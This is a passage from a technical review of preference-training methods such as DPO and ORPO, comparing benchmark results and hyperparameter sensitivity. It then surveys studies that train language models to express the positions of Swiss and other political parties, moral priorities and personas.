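| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4 | 0.69 | 7.7 |
| SFT, then ORPO's preference term alone | 24.1 | 0.84 | 15.3 |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4 | 0.85 | 17.5 |

ORPO in its original form scored far below DPO. With SFT as a separate stage, ORPO scored within the margin of error of DPO on both benchmarks, slightly ahead on one and slightly behind on the other.

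The one-stage version might have scored higher with settings outside the grid, because its best run used the highest λ (1.0) and the highest learning rate (1 × 10⁻⁵) that the researchers tried. A λ of 1.0 also worked best after two epochs, the longest run in the grid. But a wider search would have to raise the score by almost ten points to close the gap.

### Adding beta to ORPO

ORPO's preference term has no equivalent of DPO's β. Gorbatovski and colleagues added one by multiplying the log odds ratio:

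preference term = -log σ(β × log(odds ratio))

Setting β = 1 gives the original term. For a single pair, β changes the size of the gradient but not its direction. In a batch, β also changes the pairs' relative weights, because each pair's gradient is scaled by β × σ(-β × log(odds ratio)). The table shows how much of the initial scaling factor remains as a pair's odds ratio grows.

| Odds ratio | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.2 |
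|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no separation) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 80% | 90% | 96% |
| 55 | 4% | 24% | 62% |

With a low β, training keeps widening the gap in pairs that the model already separates well. This helped in the tests on general answers, where the best β values for the Llama and Mistral models were between 0.2 and 0.7. Tuning β raised ORPO's length-controlled win rate on the 8B model by 3.46 points and its win rate on a summarisation task by 7.0 points. ASFT, ORPO's pointwise relative, gained 8.27 and 43.4 points respectively.

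A dataset that mixes easy pairs with close alternatives might need a higher β. At β = 1, the easy pairs soon have little effect on training, so the model learns mostly from the pairs it still confuses. This follows from the formula, but the study didn't test such a dataset.

DPO's own β also mattered. Its best value on the 8B model was 0.003, more than 30 times smaller than the default of 0.1 in the original DPO experiments, so a comparison that leaves DPO at its default may underrate it.

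### The scores after tuning

These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The third column averages each method's three best settings as a check on lucky runs. Kimi K2.5 judged the MT-Bench responses, which are scored out of ten.

| Loss | Length-controlled win rate | Average of best three | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 10.27 | – | 2.6 | 4.14 |
| DPO (pairwise) | 26.82 | 26.16 | 19.0 | 5.31 |
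| IPO (pairwise) | 28.18 | 27.07 | 19.1 | 5.22 |
| SimPO (pairwise) | 27.65 | 26.99 | 21.5 | 5.31 |
| ORPO (pairwise) | 28.25 | 25.67 | 20.9 | 5.52 |
| APO-zero (pointwise) | 23.15 | 22.52 | 17.3 | 5.16 |
| NCA (pointwise) | 23.21 | 22.51 | 15.1 | 5.09 |
| Cal-DPO (pointwise) | 23.19 | 22.75 | 15.2 | 5.14 |
| ASFT (pointwise) | 20.82 | 20.26 | 13.5 | 4.96 |

No method clearly beat DPO. The standard errors on the win rates are about 0.8 points, and the 95% intervals on Arena-Hard extend about two points either way. ORPO has the highest win rate, but it leads DPO by only 1.4 points, and its next two settings averaged 24.4, against 25.8 for DPO's next two. Gorbatovski and colleagues also found that losses with a reference model were generally less likely to deteriorate at poor settings. A developer who can do only a few training runs may therefore be safer with DPO, even though ORPO can do just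 as well.

The gap between pairwise and pointwise losses is much clearer. Every pairwise loss beat every pointwise one on all three benchmarks. Of the 70 ways to divide the eight methods into two groups of four, the actual division gave the largest difference, so the p-value is 1/70, or 0.014. The same separation appeared with Mistral 7B.

ORPO and ASFT are especially useful for isolating the effect of comparing responses, because both score a response by its odds but only ORPO compares the scores of the two responses. ORPO's win rate was 7.4 points higher. Whether a loss used odds or a reference model mattered much less.

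With the 3B model, the methods performed about equally, with length-controlled win rates between 10.3 and 11.4. The choice of loss also made little difference on summarisation with the same model. Models trained with seven of the eight losses won 90% to 93% of comparisons with reference summaries, and the model trained with ASFT won 87%. All eight did far better than SFT alone, which won 36%.

Which pairwise loss performs best depends on the benchmark. With Mistral 7B, IPO had a higher length-controlled win rate than SimPO (24.5 against 23.1), but SimPO scored higher on Arena-Hard (22.3 against 15.9).

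### Why comparing the two responses might help

Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap to what they call prompt-specific bias, the average score the model gives to all responses to a prompt. This average varies between prompts for reasons unrelated to which response is better.

Suppose a chosen response has a score of 3 and a rejected one has a score of 1, so the model already ranks them correctly. With β = 1, a pairwise loss such as ORPO's preference term pushes the first score up by 0.12 and the second down by 0.12, which leaves their average unchanged. ASFT pushes the first score up by 0.05 and the second down by 0.73. Most of that push lowers the average score for the prompt, which doesn't improve the ranking unless it also changes the gap between the two scores.

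They suspect that this wasted capacity is what limits pointwise losses. If so, the effect should be small when the task is so easy that the model has capacity to spare, or so hard that the model can't remove the bias anyway, and largest in between.

This hypothesis was tested with a toy model that had one hidden layer of one to eight units. Each of 2,000 examples had a prompt (a number between 0 and 1) and two responses of different quality. In the biased version, both responses to any prompt below 0.5 got an extra 0.9 points. Without the bias, models trained with pointwise and pairwise losses ranked the responses equally well. With it, the pointwise models removed more of the bias but ranked less accurately than the pairwise models at three hidden units, and the gap closed once the network had more than four. Results from the trained 8B models also fit the hypothesis, since the pairwise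 ones retained more prompt-specific bias. Results from the 3B models were mixed.

The toy experiment shows that the mechanism can work as described. It's weaker evidence that the same mechanism operated in the language models, because nobody measured beforehand how hard each task was for each model. Without that measurement, one can explain any tie between two losses by saying that the task was too easy or too hard.

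### Mathematics, where no judge is needed

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge responses. To avoid this, the researchers repeated the comparison on mathematics problems, whose answers a program can check. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on about 78,000 worked solutions and 53,000 pairs, then averaged the success rates on six benchmarks.

| Loss | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
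|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 22.2% | 24.0% |
| DPO | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| IPO | 30.0% | 32.3% |
| SimPO | 28.9% | 31.5% |
| ORPO | 29.7% | 32.8% |
| Pointwise losses (range) | 28.4–29.4% | 30.8–31.0% |

DPO had the highest average at both sizes, though its lead over ORPO at 14B was only 0.01 points. All the pairwise losses again beat all the pointwise ones at 14B, but not at 7B.

The mathematics experiments also compare pairwise and pointwise training more directly, using the score from another method, AlphaPO, in both kinds of loss. At 14B, the pairwise version solved 31.6% of problems and the pointwise version 29.2%. At 7B, the figures were 29.5% and 29.2%. Since only the form of the loss changed, this is stronger evidence than the comparison of eight methods that differ in several ways.

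The best β for ORPO was 0.001 on the 7B model and 0.005 on the 14B model, at least 40 times smaller than the best values for general answers. This suggests that a setting that works on one kind of data can be far from the best value for another.

### Other comparisons since 2025

*Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs* (2025) found the same for ORPO's learning rate. The 8 × 10⁻⁶ that ORPO's designers recommend made the model much worse at mathematics, and the best run used 5 × 10⁻⁷. The model from that run solved 79.0% of the GSM8K school problems and 50.8% of a harder set. This was the best result of any fine-tuning method on data from Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many partial solutions. SimPO was consistently ahead on data generated by a different method, so the best loss depended on the data.

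The best learning rate also depends on where training starts. In the ICML study, ORPO did best at 1 × 10⁻⁵ from a base model, but at 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ after SFT. A developer who adds an SFT stage but keeps ORPO's recommended rate would be using a rate around 20 times too high.

Mahadik (2026), in *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, reached a similar conclusion about DPO after testing a dense grid of settings on models of several sizes from one family. The best learning rate changed with model size, and settings tuned on one dataset didn't transfer to another. Short trial runs indicated which settings would work, which makes tuning practical for a small project.

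But tuning doesn't always matter much. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, changing DPO's learning rate or β made only modest differences when the task was to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. DPO probably had little left to change, because the model had already been trained with SFT for nine epochs and the rejected response was just the wrong label.

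Several newer comparisons include ORPO without tuning it. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) tries one setting per method, and its learning rate is ten times as high for ORPO as for DPO. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) uses recommended settings, and its rate is eight times as high for ORPO. These choices may be reasonable, but any difference between the trained models could come from the settings as easily as from the losses.

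*ConfPO* (2025) reports that in earlier work SimPO improved significantly on DPO, while other variants, including ORPO, showed no consistent advantage. The tuned results support the claim about ORPO, but give less support to the one about SimPO. On the 8B model, SimPO led DPO by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.5 on Arena-Hard, with overlapping intervals.

Preference training can also make a model revise its output more often without making the result better. *Autoregressive, Yet Revisable* (2026) trained a model to correct insecure code while writing it. The model made 3.12 times as many revisions after DPO as after SFT, and 2.74 times as many after SimPO, but its code was about equally secure and useful after all three methods. The paper concludes that SFT is more stable for this task when data is limited.

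### Good answers and the right position

None of these benchmarks measures whether the model stated the right position. If one model recommends vouchers for poor families and another recommends more money for every school, and both write equally well, AlpacaEval's judge has no reason to prefer either. A good and a bad answer in UltraFeedback can also differ in accuracy, detail and tone at once, while two party positions may differ in one clause. The ranking of losses could change on pairs this close, especially because some losses are more prone to likelihood displacement than others.

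*From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) is closer to the task, because it used data that several teams had built from normative frameworks, which describe how a model should behave. The evaluation compared models on each team's own prompts and on prompts from other teams. On the first team's 50 prompts, the SFT model beat the starting model in 64% of cases and lost in 2%. Adding DPO hardly changed this result. In a direct comparison, the model with DPO won 12% of cases and the SFT model won 10%, and the rest were ties or joint failures.

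For the second team, DPO made little difference on the team's own 50 prompts (32% against 28%), but the model with DPO won by 40% to 22% on 100 prompts from other teams. A gap that large would occur about 3% of the time if the two models were equally good, and this is one of four comparisons, so the evidence isn't strong. The paper reports no significant result for either team here, but its test compares results on a team's own prompts with results on other teams' prompts, so the lack of significance doesn't show that SFT and DPO work equally well.

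None of these comparisons tested positions directly, which would require training models with SFT, DPO and ORPO on the same party's answers, tuning each method, and counting how often each model writes the close alternative on new questions.

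## The Swiss study that taught one model the views of rival parties

In a study published at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2024, Stammbach and colleagues compared SFT with ORPO on party positions. They chose ORPO because they expected it to push apart answers that differ only subtly depending on the party named in the prompt. The ORPO model beat the SFT model on word overlap, similarity to human text and human judgement. It's less clear that the rejected responses caused the improvement, or that the model learned to tell neighbouring parties apart.

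### Comments by candidates

The data came from smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with the candidates who agree with them most. Political scientists draft the survey, which both voters and candidates take. About 85% of candidates have a profile. Candidates answer 30 or 75 questions and can add a comment to explain an answer. The researchers collected comments of at least five words from the elections of 2015, 2019 and 2023.

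| Part of the data | Comments | Issues | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 92,986 | 203 | 75.5% | 22.2% | 2.2% |
| Development | 4,262 | 7 | 76.8% | 21.0% | 2.3% |
| Test | 5,488 | 7 | 78.4% | 19.3% | 2.2% |

The development and test questions came from the 2023 survey and hadn't appeared in the earlier ones. The model therefore had to infer each party's view on questions it had never trained on, which is what developers usually need a model to do. But the test covers only seven questions, however many comments there are on each.

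Each prompt specified a party, a language and an issue. For each chosen comment, the researchers sampled a rejected comment on the same issue and in the same language from another party's candidates.

Some of these pairs must have been close alternatives by chance. If rejected comments were drawn in proportion to the number of comments per party, a comment from the SP (the Social Democrats) would be paired with one from the Greens or Young Greens about 13% of the time, and with one from the right-wing SVP about 7% of the time. The paper also lists the Young Greens separately from the Greens, and Die Mitte separately from the CVP, which merged into it in 2021. If the researchers used these labels when drawing rejected comments, some pairs may have contained two comments from the same party.

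Even two real rivals may agree, and the loss then lowers the probability of the position it is meant to teach. The researchers don't describe removing such pairs. The damage is probably small under ORPO with a low λ, because the SFT term is much stronger than the penalty on the rejected comment.

The chosen comment can also misrepresent its party, because the candidate who wrote it may disagree with the party, and a model that imitates individual candidates will sometimes imitate a dissenter. Barmettler scores smartvote answers as 100 for yes, 75 for rather yes, 25 for rather no and 0 for no, and measures disagreement by the squared difference. On this scale, agreement between elected members of the same party is 88.6%, the same as if two members gave opposite answers to about one question in nine and identical answers to the rest.

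### One question, four answers

The researchers trained the instruction-following version of Llama 3 8B with low-rank adapters, storing the original parameters at 4 bits each to save memory. They compared SFT and ORPO versions of it with the untrained model and with ChatGPT, which at the time meant GPT-3.5. These are the ORPO model's answers to the question whether the state should do more for equal educational opportunities:

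| Party | Leaning | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| SP | Centre-left | "Equal opportunities are the foundation of our state." |
| Die Mitte | Centre | "Funding is important, but not only for low-income families." |
| FDP | Centre-right | "The cantons are responsible for providing schools." |
| SVP | Right-wing | "Promoting low-achieving pupils is not the solution." |

ChatGPT gave word-for-word the same answer for the SP and the SVP. Stammbach and colleagues rated all four ORPO answers as close to the relevant party's real stance, though they chose the example and did the rating themselves.

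The ORPO answers clearly differ from one another, but their positions are less clear. The SP answer doesn't specify whether the state should do more, and a candidate of almost any party could have written it. The FDP answer shifts the question to the cantons, Switzerland's member states, and the reader has to infer that the answer is no.

The training data may explain this, because each candidate's comment appears next to the yes or no the candidate has already chosen and doesn't have to repeat the stance. In one sample comment, on cutting welfare for large families and young adults, the candidate writes only that one should look at the individual people concerned. A developer could put the candidate's survey answer before each comment, so that the model learns to state the position before explaining it.

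The researchers also generated overviews by collecting an answer for every party and having a ChatGPT model summarise the answers. The summary of ChatGPT's own answers described a broad consensus in favour of more state action and vouchers. The summary of the ORPO answers described a disagreement, with some parties wanting more state involvement, others leaving schools to the cantons, and others finding current opportunities sufficient. When a model fails to separate the parties' positions, a summary of its answers can therefore show agreement where the parties disagree.

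### Word overlap between parties

To measure how much the answers varied, the researchers used Jaccard similarity, the number of words two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. They computed it between the answers for different parties on the same issue and averaged the results.

Both kinds of training made the answers for different parties less alike, ORPO more so than SFT. The ORPO model's average overlap was 0.24, roughly half that of ChatGPT or the untrained Llama model. SFT reduced the overlap by 30% compared with ChatGPT, which would put it at about 0.34.

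But word overlap is a poor measure of whether two positions differ, as these invented answers show:

| Compared with "Yes, the state should pay for vouchers" | Shared words | Words in either | Jaccard | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "No, the state should not pay for vouchers" | 6 | 9 | 0.67 | Opposite |
| "Give low earners money towards a school of their choice" | 0 | 17 | 0 | Practically the same |

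A model that answered at random would also get a low overlap. The study's results do not include two comparisons that would help rule this out. One is the overlap between several answers for the same party, which should be higher than the overlap between parties. The other is the overlap between real comments from different parties, which would show whether 0.24 is about right or the model exaggerates the differences.

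Some of the ORPO model's lower overlap may also come from its shorter answers, since longer texts share more common words such as "the" and "for". On the education question, ChatGPT wrote one or two long sentences, while the ORPO model wrote fewer than ten words.

### Likeness to real comments

The other automatic measure, MAUVE, compares a collection of machine-written texts with human-written ones. A language model converts each text into a list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists. MAUVE groups these lists into clusters, then compares the share of machine texts that falls in each cluster with the share of human texts that does. The score is near 1 when the shares match and near 0 when the two collections fall in different clusters.

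The researchers used a multilingual model for the conversion, because the comments were in three languages. These are the scores on the seven test issues:

| Model | What it had to learn from | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, untrained | Nothing | 0.03 |
| ChatGPT | Nothing | 0.25 |
| Llama 3, SFT | Training comments | 0.48 |
| Llama 3, ORPO | Training comments, chosen and rejected | 0.71 |

On the development issues, ORPO's lead over SFT was smaller (0.63 against 0.48). A different multilingual model produced the same ranking, so the result doesn't depend on one way of converting the texts. The 95% intervals for the two trained models are at most ±0.05, but they come from five runs with different samples of human comments, so they don't include the variation from retraining the models or choosing seven other issues.

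The researchers suggest that the untrained models scored lowest because they had not learned what such comments look like. Style may therefore account for much of these scores, since a model can learn to write short, blunt comments without learning what any party wants.

MAUVE also can't detect whether each answer matches the party named in the prompt, at least if it is computed on the pooled answers for all parties, as the single score per model suggests. Suppose a model gave the SP's answers whenever the prompt named the SVP, and the SVP's whenever it named the SP. With equally many prompts for each party, the pool would contain the same texts as if the model had not swapped them, and the score would be the same.

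### What people preferred

A human judge can check whether an answer reflects the party's view, so the human evaluation is the most relevant evidence in the study. A Swiss political science graduate with a strong interest in the country's politics judged a random sample of 200 items. Each item showed the prompt, two answers from different models and some real comments for reference. The annotator chose the better answer or marked both or neither as good, and rated their own knowledge of the party's stance from one to five.

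People preferred the ORPO model's answers in about 60% of cases. The SFT model and the models without training all had similar win rates, even though the SFT model's MAUVE score was nearly twice ChatGPT's. This suggests that a higher MAUVE score doesn't necessarily mean a more accurate account of the party's view.

ORPO's 60% win rate is weak evidence that it beats SFT in particular, because the figure combines its comparisons with SFT, untrained Llama and ChatGPT. If the sample covered the six pairings of these four systems evenly, about 100 items involved ORPO and only about 33 compared it with SFT. A 60% win rate has a margin of error of about ten points either way with 100 items and about 17 points with 33.

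The researchers and the mayor of a Swiss city judged 40 items together to check the annotator. They discussed what a good answer would contain before they saw the models' output. They then measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect.

| Items compared | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Main comparison | 0.33 |
| Main comparison, without penalising answers marked as similar in quality | 0.69 |
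| Annotator quite sure or certain of the party's stance | 0.61 |
| Annotator had less than a reasonable guess (dropped from the results) | 0.34 |

These figures are hard to compare, because the researchers describe 0.34 as much lower than their main result, which fits only the 0.69, and 0.61 as higher, which fits only the 0.33. Still, ORPO's lead grew when they counted only the items on which the annotator was confident, as one would expect if its answers were more accurate.

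The instructions may have helped ORPO too. They defined the better answer as the one that most closely reflected the real comments and matched the party's stance. A short, blunt answer resembles those comments even if its content is vague.

### Whether the rejected comments made the difference

The SFT and ORPO models differed in more than the penalty on rejected comments. The researchers took the SFT settings from the team that built Zephyr and the ORPO settings from Hong and colleagues, and tuned neither. Differences in the learning rate or the number of passes through the data could have produced some of ORPO's lead.

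Hong and colleagues used low values of λ for their main models, and at λ = 0.1 ORPO separated the worked pair of similar responses only slightly faster than SFT. Such a small penalty is unlikely to have raised MAUVE from 0.48 to 0.71 by itself. But comments by rival candidates may be much less alike than the worked pair, which would make the penalty more effective.

Two more training runs could settle the matter, and the researchers have released the data and code needed for them. One would keep ORPO's settings but set λ to zero, which turns it into SFT. Any remaining lead over the original SFT model would come from the settings. The other would keep λ but draw the rejected comments from candidates of the same party. If that model did as well as the original ORPO model, the improvement would not come from contrasting parties.

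The study is even less informative about DPO. The researchers tried DPO with Zephyr's settings and separately tried reinforcement learning from human feedback, but dropped both because the models "did not pass initial vibes tests". An earlier attempt to use DPO with Mistral models and more attributes, such as canton, age and gender, also failed. Tuned DPO has matched tuned ORPO on general tasks, so these failures may be due more to the settings than to the DPO loss.

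In another preliminary experiment, the researchers trained models on comments labelled for or against a proposal instead of by party. Judging by eye, they found the ORPO model's answers more varied than those of untrained models and more creative than the SFT model's. This suggests the effect isn't specific to party labels, but they didn't evaluate the results thoroughly.

The study's biggest weakness as evidence about close alternatives is that it averages its results over parties. A model that separated the SP from the SVP perfectly but gave the Greens' answers for the SP could have scored much the same. To test for this, a judge could read each answer without its prompt and guess which party it came from, then do the same with real comments as a baseline. If the judge mistook 30% of the model's SP answers and 28% of real SP comments for Green ones, the model would be separating the two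 parties about as well as their own candidates do.

### A later test with yes-or-no answers

Nobody seems to have repeated the original comparison with tuned settings. The closest follow-up, *Reasoning Boosts Opinion Alignment in LLMs* (Berdoz, Billeter and colleagues, 2026), reported much worse results for ORPO. The researchers used the 2023 smartvote survey and trained a separate model for each of 18 candidates, three from each of six parties. Each model trained on 48 questions, then answered 12 new ones, one per topic. The researchers reduced the four possible answers to yes and no so they could check the stance directly.

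They compared ORPO, using the Swiss study's hyperparameters, with SFT on arguments that a larger model had written for the survey questions. They also tried SFT followed by reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the model wrote several short arguments for each question, each ending in an answer. Training then reinforced the arguments with above-average rewards. The reward depended mostly on whether the answer matched the candidate's.

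The table gives macro-F1 scores in percent, with accuracy in brackets. The F1 score for yes combines the share of the model's yes answers that are right with the share of the candidate's yes answers that the model matches. Macro-F1 averages this score with the equivalent score for no, so a model can't do well by always giving the same answer.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Magistral 24B |
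|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0 (50.0) | 50.0 (50.0) | 50.0 (50.0) |
| ORPO | 43.5 (59.2) | 23.9 (39.0) | 23.3 (35.9) |
| SFT | 63.4 (67.2) | 61.1 (65.2) | 67.6 (70.8) |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 66.9 (70.5) | 65.1 (71.3) | 70.7 (73.9) |

ORPO also had a lower macro-F1 than SFT with all three models on two other datasets, which covered German parties and American voters.

Accuracies of 36% and 39% on yes-or-no questions are below the 50% expected from random guessing, and a model that had merely failed to learn the candidate's views should do better. These models more likely gave the same answer almost every time or wrote text that the scoring program couldn't read. Berdoz and colleagues don't explain the low scores or describe how they built ORPO's preference pairs.

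The settings may also explain this result. The Swiss study used them to train on nearly 93,000 comments, while each new model had only 48 questions. SFT ran for 800 steps at a learning rate about six times the 8 × 10⁻⁶ that ORPO's designers recommend. If ORPO ran at the recommended rate, its training may have been too weak to teach even the answer format. The result therefore doesn't overturn the Swiss study, which trained on far more data and evaluated free text.

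The SFT scores show how hard it is to infer a politician's stance on a new question. Even the best method got about a quarter of the answers wrong, when guessing would get half wrong. Berdoz and colleagues also placed the candidates and that method's models on a two-dimensional map of Swiss politics. On average, the models of right-wing candidates were further left than the candidates themselves, and those of left-wing and centrist candidates were further right. This could mean that the models were mixing in rival positions, but random mistakes would also move the model of a candidate on either wing towards the centre.

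With Llama, the models of left-wing candidates were the most accurate. To find out whether Llama's leanings caused this, the researchers reversed every survey answer and trained again. Scores rose for the right-wing candidates, whose reversed answers were left-wing, and fell for the left-wing ones. But the right-wing candidates still didn't reach the left-wing candidates' original scores, so Llama's leanings explain at most part of the gap. A method that works well for one party may not work equally well for its rivals.

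## Other models trained towards a position, and how far the training carries over

Besides the Swiss study and its follow-up, researchers have used chosen and rejected responses to teach models left- and right-wing politics, party manifestos, moral priorities and whole personalities. Most of these studies used an opposed answer or the model's default answer as the rejected response, and only one compared SFT with DPO on the same examples. But several tested things the Swiss study didn't, such as whether a position taught in English also appears in French.

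### Left and right from social media posts

*PoliTune* (Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, 2024) trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to lean left or right. The training data started as posts from Truth Social, which has a conservative audience, and from Democratic-leaning Reddit forums. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, removed posts without clear political content and wrote an instruction for each remaining post that the post could answer. It then wrote a chosen response in line with one American party and a rejected response in line with the other. This produced 2,800 pairs for the right and 2,300 for the left.

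The prompt for the rejected responses asked for a similar length and similar argument points, so the two responses often share most of their wording. In one right-leaning pair, both analyse the effect of President Biden's policies on the economy and society, but the chosen response finds "devastating consequences" and the rejected one finds "positive consequences". A model can't use length to tell the responses in such pairs apart. But because their positions are opposed, these pairs don't teach a model to tell one left-wing policy from another.

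After DPO, Llama 3 moved to the intended side whether it was trained towards the left or the right, and Mistral moved to the right after right-wing training. The evidence is curves from the Political Compass and from GPT-4's ratings of a few answers, including the models' opinions of Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders.

The comparison with SFT is unfair, because the SFT models trained on the raw posts and the DPO models trained on Llama 3 70B's polished prose. Asked whether controlling inflation matters more than controlling unemployment, the SFT model wrote "i strongly agree. unemployment is a sign of a bad economy." The DPO model wrote a full paragraph. Agiza and colleagues acknowledge that the data explain much of this difference in style. SFT on the chosen responses alone would have separated the effect of the data from the effect of the loss. Agiza and colleagues describe how to build such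 a dataset, but it isn't among the four they list in their experiments.

The paragraph on inflation also shows a model using one side's language to give the other side's answer. The model strongly agreed that inflation matters more, which is usually the right-wing answer, but defended this by promising a "more equitable economy". The paper doesn't label this model as left- or right-leaning, but its other answers sound left-wing. SFT led to a similar problem when the Mistral model trained on left-wing posts described itself as a libertarian.

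### Party manifestos and the habit of neutrality

*Digital Pantheon* trained models towards narrower positions, those in the 2019 manifestos of Flemish parties. Gemma 3 27B generated questions a citizen might ask from each manifesto passage, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The chosen answer stated the party's policy in the first person, while the rejected one argued from an opposing ideology or was noncommittal. Each party's model, also based on Gemma 3 27B, then went through five epochs of SFT on the chosen answers and three epochs of DPO on the pairs.

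The three parties in the simulated negotiations governed together in real life, so the simulation needed models that could distinguish between parties with similar positions. But the rejected answers would have included a similar party's position only if Gemma happened to generate it.

The paper justifies the DPO stage by claiming that SFT adds only a "stylistic overlay" and leaves intact the model's tendency towards neutrality, which returns under adversarial prompting. It presents no measurements to support this claim, and lists ablations of SFT, DPO and document retrieval as future work.

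The claim also doesn't fit the Swiss example, where one SFT step cut the neutral answer from 0.80 to 0.32. Measurements on real models don't fit it either. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (*Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.2 1B on liberal or conservative data, apparently without a preference loss. They collected 105 open-ended responses to each of 105 political statements, and another model sorted the responses into degrees of agreement or non-answers. The table gives the share of non-answers.

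| Model | Before fine-tuning | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 92.55% | 0.42% | 1.66% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.02% | 3.54% | 12.56% |

Fine-tuning therefore nearly eliminated neutrality on direct questions. Wachter and colleagues suggest that Llama kept more of it because they trained it with low-rank adapters, while all of GPT-3.5 was trainable. *Digital Pantheon* also used adapters, so its SFT models may have kept some neutrality. None of the 105 statements was an attempt to push a model back into neutrality, so the claim about adversarial prompting is still open. Asking a party's model the same hostile questions before and after the DPO stage would test that claim.

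The simulated negotiations don't show how far the training carries over. An automatic classifier traced 57.4% of the points in the final agreements to a party's manifesto, either intact or weakened, and found no source for another 22.1%. But the program inserted relevant manifesto passages into the prompts throughout, so the models could have taken the parties' positions from those passages. In an informal test, an untrained model leading the coalition talks favoured moderate parties, while a party-trained one didn't. Training therefore probably had an effect, but this test doesn't separate the effect of SFT from that of DPO.

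### Moral dilemmas with two possible answers

In *Geometry of Values*, Agarwal and Choudhury (2026) ran the only comparison of SFT and DPO on identical examples. Each example is a short story with a question and two options. In one, a teenager learns that a younger sibling has been lying about homework and must either tell their parents or keep the secret. A model trained to put honesty first should choose to tell the parents.

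GPT-4o wrote 4,000 dilemmas for each of three conflicts: honesty against justice, justice against autonomy, and autonomy against honesty. The quality was uneven, and a second model proposed edits to 4,055 of the 12,000. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters on 3,200 dilemmas per conflict for five epochs. The models had to answer with a single letter, and for DPO the right letter was the chosen response and the other was the rejected one.

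Before training, the models often picked whichever option came first. After training with either SFT or DPO, they scored about 98% or more on new dilemmas from the same generator. On 60 dilemmas written by people, the SFT models scored above 90% and the DPO models scored slightly lower.

The formulas predict DPO's lack of benefit on a task with two answers. If A and B are the only possible answers, then 1 - P(A) equals P(B). An SFT step on A raises A's score by this amount and lowers B's score by the same amount, so shared features cancel just as they do in DPO. The gradients of the two losses point in the same direction and differ only in size. In free text, many other answers are possible, so SFT on A no longer lowers only B's score.

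Some of the high accuracy may come from learning how GPT-4o tends to write each kind of option, although the results on human-written dilemmas suggest this isn't the only reason. Prompting was less reliable. When told which value to prefer, GPT-5 mini picked the intended option in 57.0% to 99.8% of cases, depending on the conflict and language. In Hindi, it chose honesty over justice in 64.5% of cases without instructions and in 61.8% when told to prefer honesty.

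### Character from a written constitution

In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt each of 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. For each persona, they wrote a constitution, a short description of how the model should behave, using about ten first-person statements.

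The pairs required no human labels. A teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the chosen responses by answering each prompt in character with the constitution in its context. The model in training wrote the rejected responses by answering the same prompts without the constitution. The prompts came from a general dataset and from a new set written to bring out each statement in the constitution, which greatly reduced the number of examples needed. The loss was DPO with a small SFT term on the chosen response and a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

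SFT came after DPO, the reverse of the usual order. Each DPO-trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers then fine-tuned it on these texts. They wanted the model to supply details of the character that the constitution had left out.

To measure the results, the researchers told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing which it had chosen. A judge model then guessed the trait from the answer. The researchers used 25,000 such answers to calculate Elo scores, a type of rating from chess, for about 150 traits.

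This measure could distinguish similar personas. The "flourishing" persona, which puts humanity's interests first, and the "loving" persona both moved away from traits such as arrogance. But the flourishing persona became more concerned with ethics and less sycophantic, while the loving one became gentler and more contemplative. Neither persona was trained with the other's answers as rejected responses, so a model can sometimes learn a distinction without pairs that target it. However, the measure shows which traits changed most, not how often one persona gives the other's answer.

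The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings also rose, from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after. Maiya and colleagues interpret this as convergence on the same persona. But all three models had learned from GLM 4.5 Air, which was also the judge, so they may partly have converged on GLM's habits. The training pairs could teach those habits because the chosen and rejected responses always came from different models. Having GLM write the rejected responses too, without the constitution, would remove that difference.

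The researchers compared their method with prompting and with activation steering, which adds a fixed set of numbers to the model's internal state while it writes. Neither comparison shows whether the rejected responses helped. Also, unlike positions, personas mostly affect tone. In the paper's example, every persona refused to tell a user where to buy steroids, each in its own style.

### New issues and other languages

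No set of training pairs can cover every question in every language. Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025), in *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, tested how far DPO carries over to new statements and languages. They took 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from English-language manifestos in seven countries and asked the model whether it agreed with each. They used every statement twice, with the answer options in opposite orders, for a total of 20,000 examples.

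For the left-wing model, the chosen responses agreed with left-wing statements and disagreed with right-wing ones, and the rejected responses did the opposite. Agreement was the chosen response half the time, so a model couldn't lower the loss by agreeing with everything. The experiment covered left- and right-wing versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5, but included no SFT version for comparison.

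The test used 239 statements from European voting advice websites. On most issues, both models moved to the intended side, and they moved further right than left because they had started on the left. The test statements were new, but the researchers had selected the training data to cover the same eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. The shift was weaker when they instead selected training statements using a general left-right scale. Weeber and colleagues suspect that too many of those statements were about unrelated topics. If so, the training carries over better to new statements about a familiar issue than to new issues.

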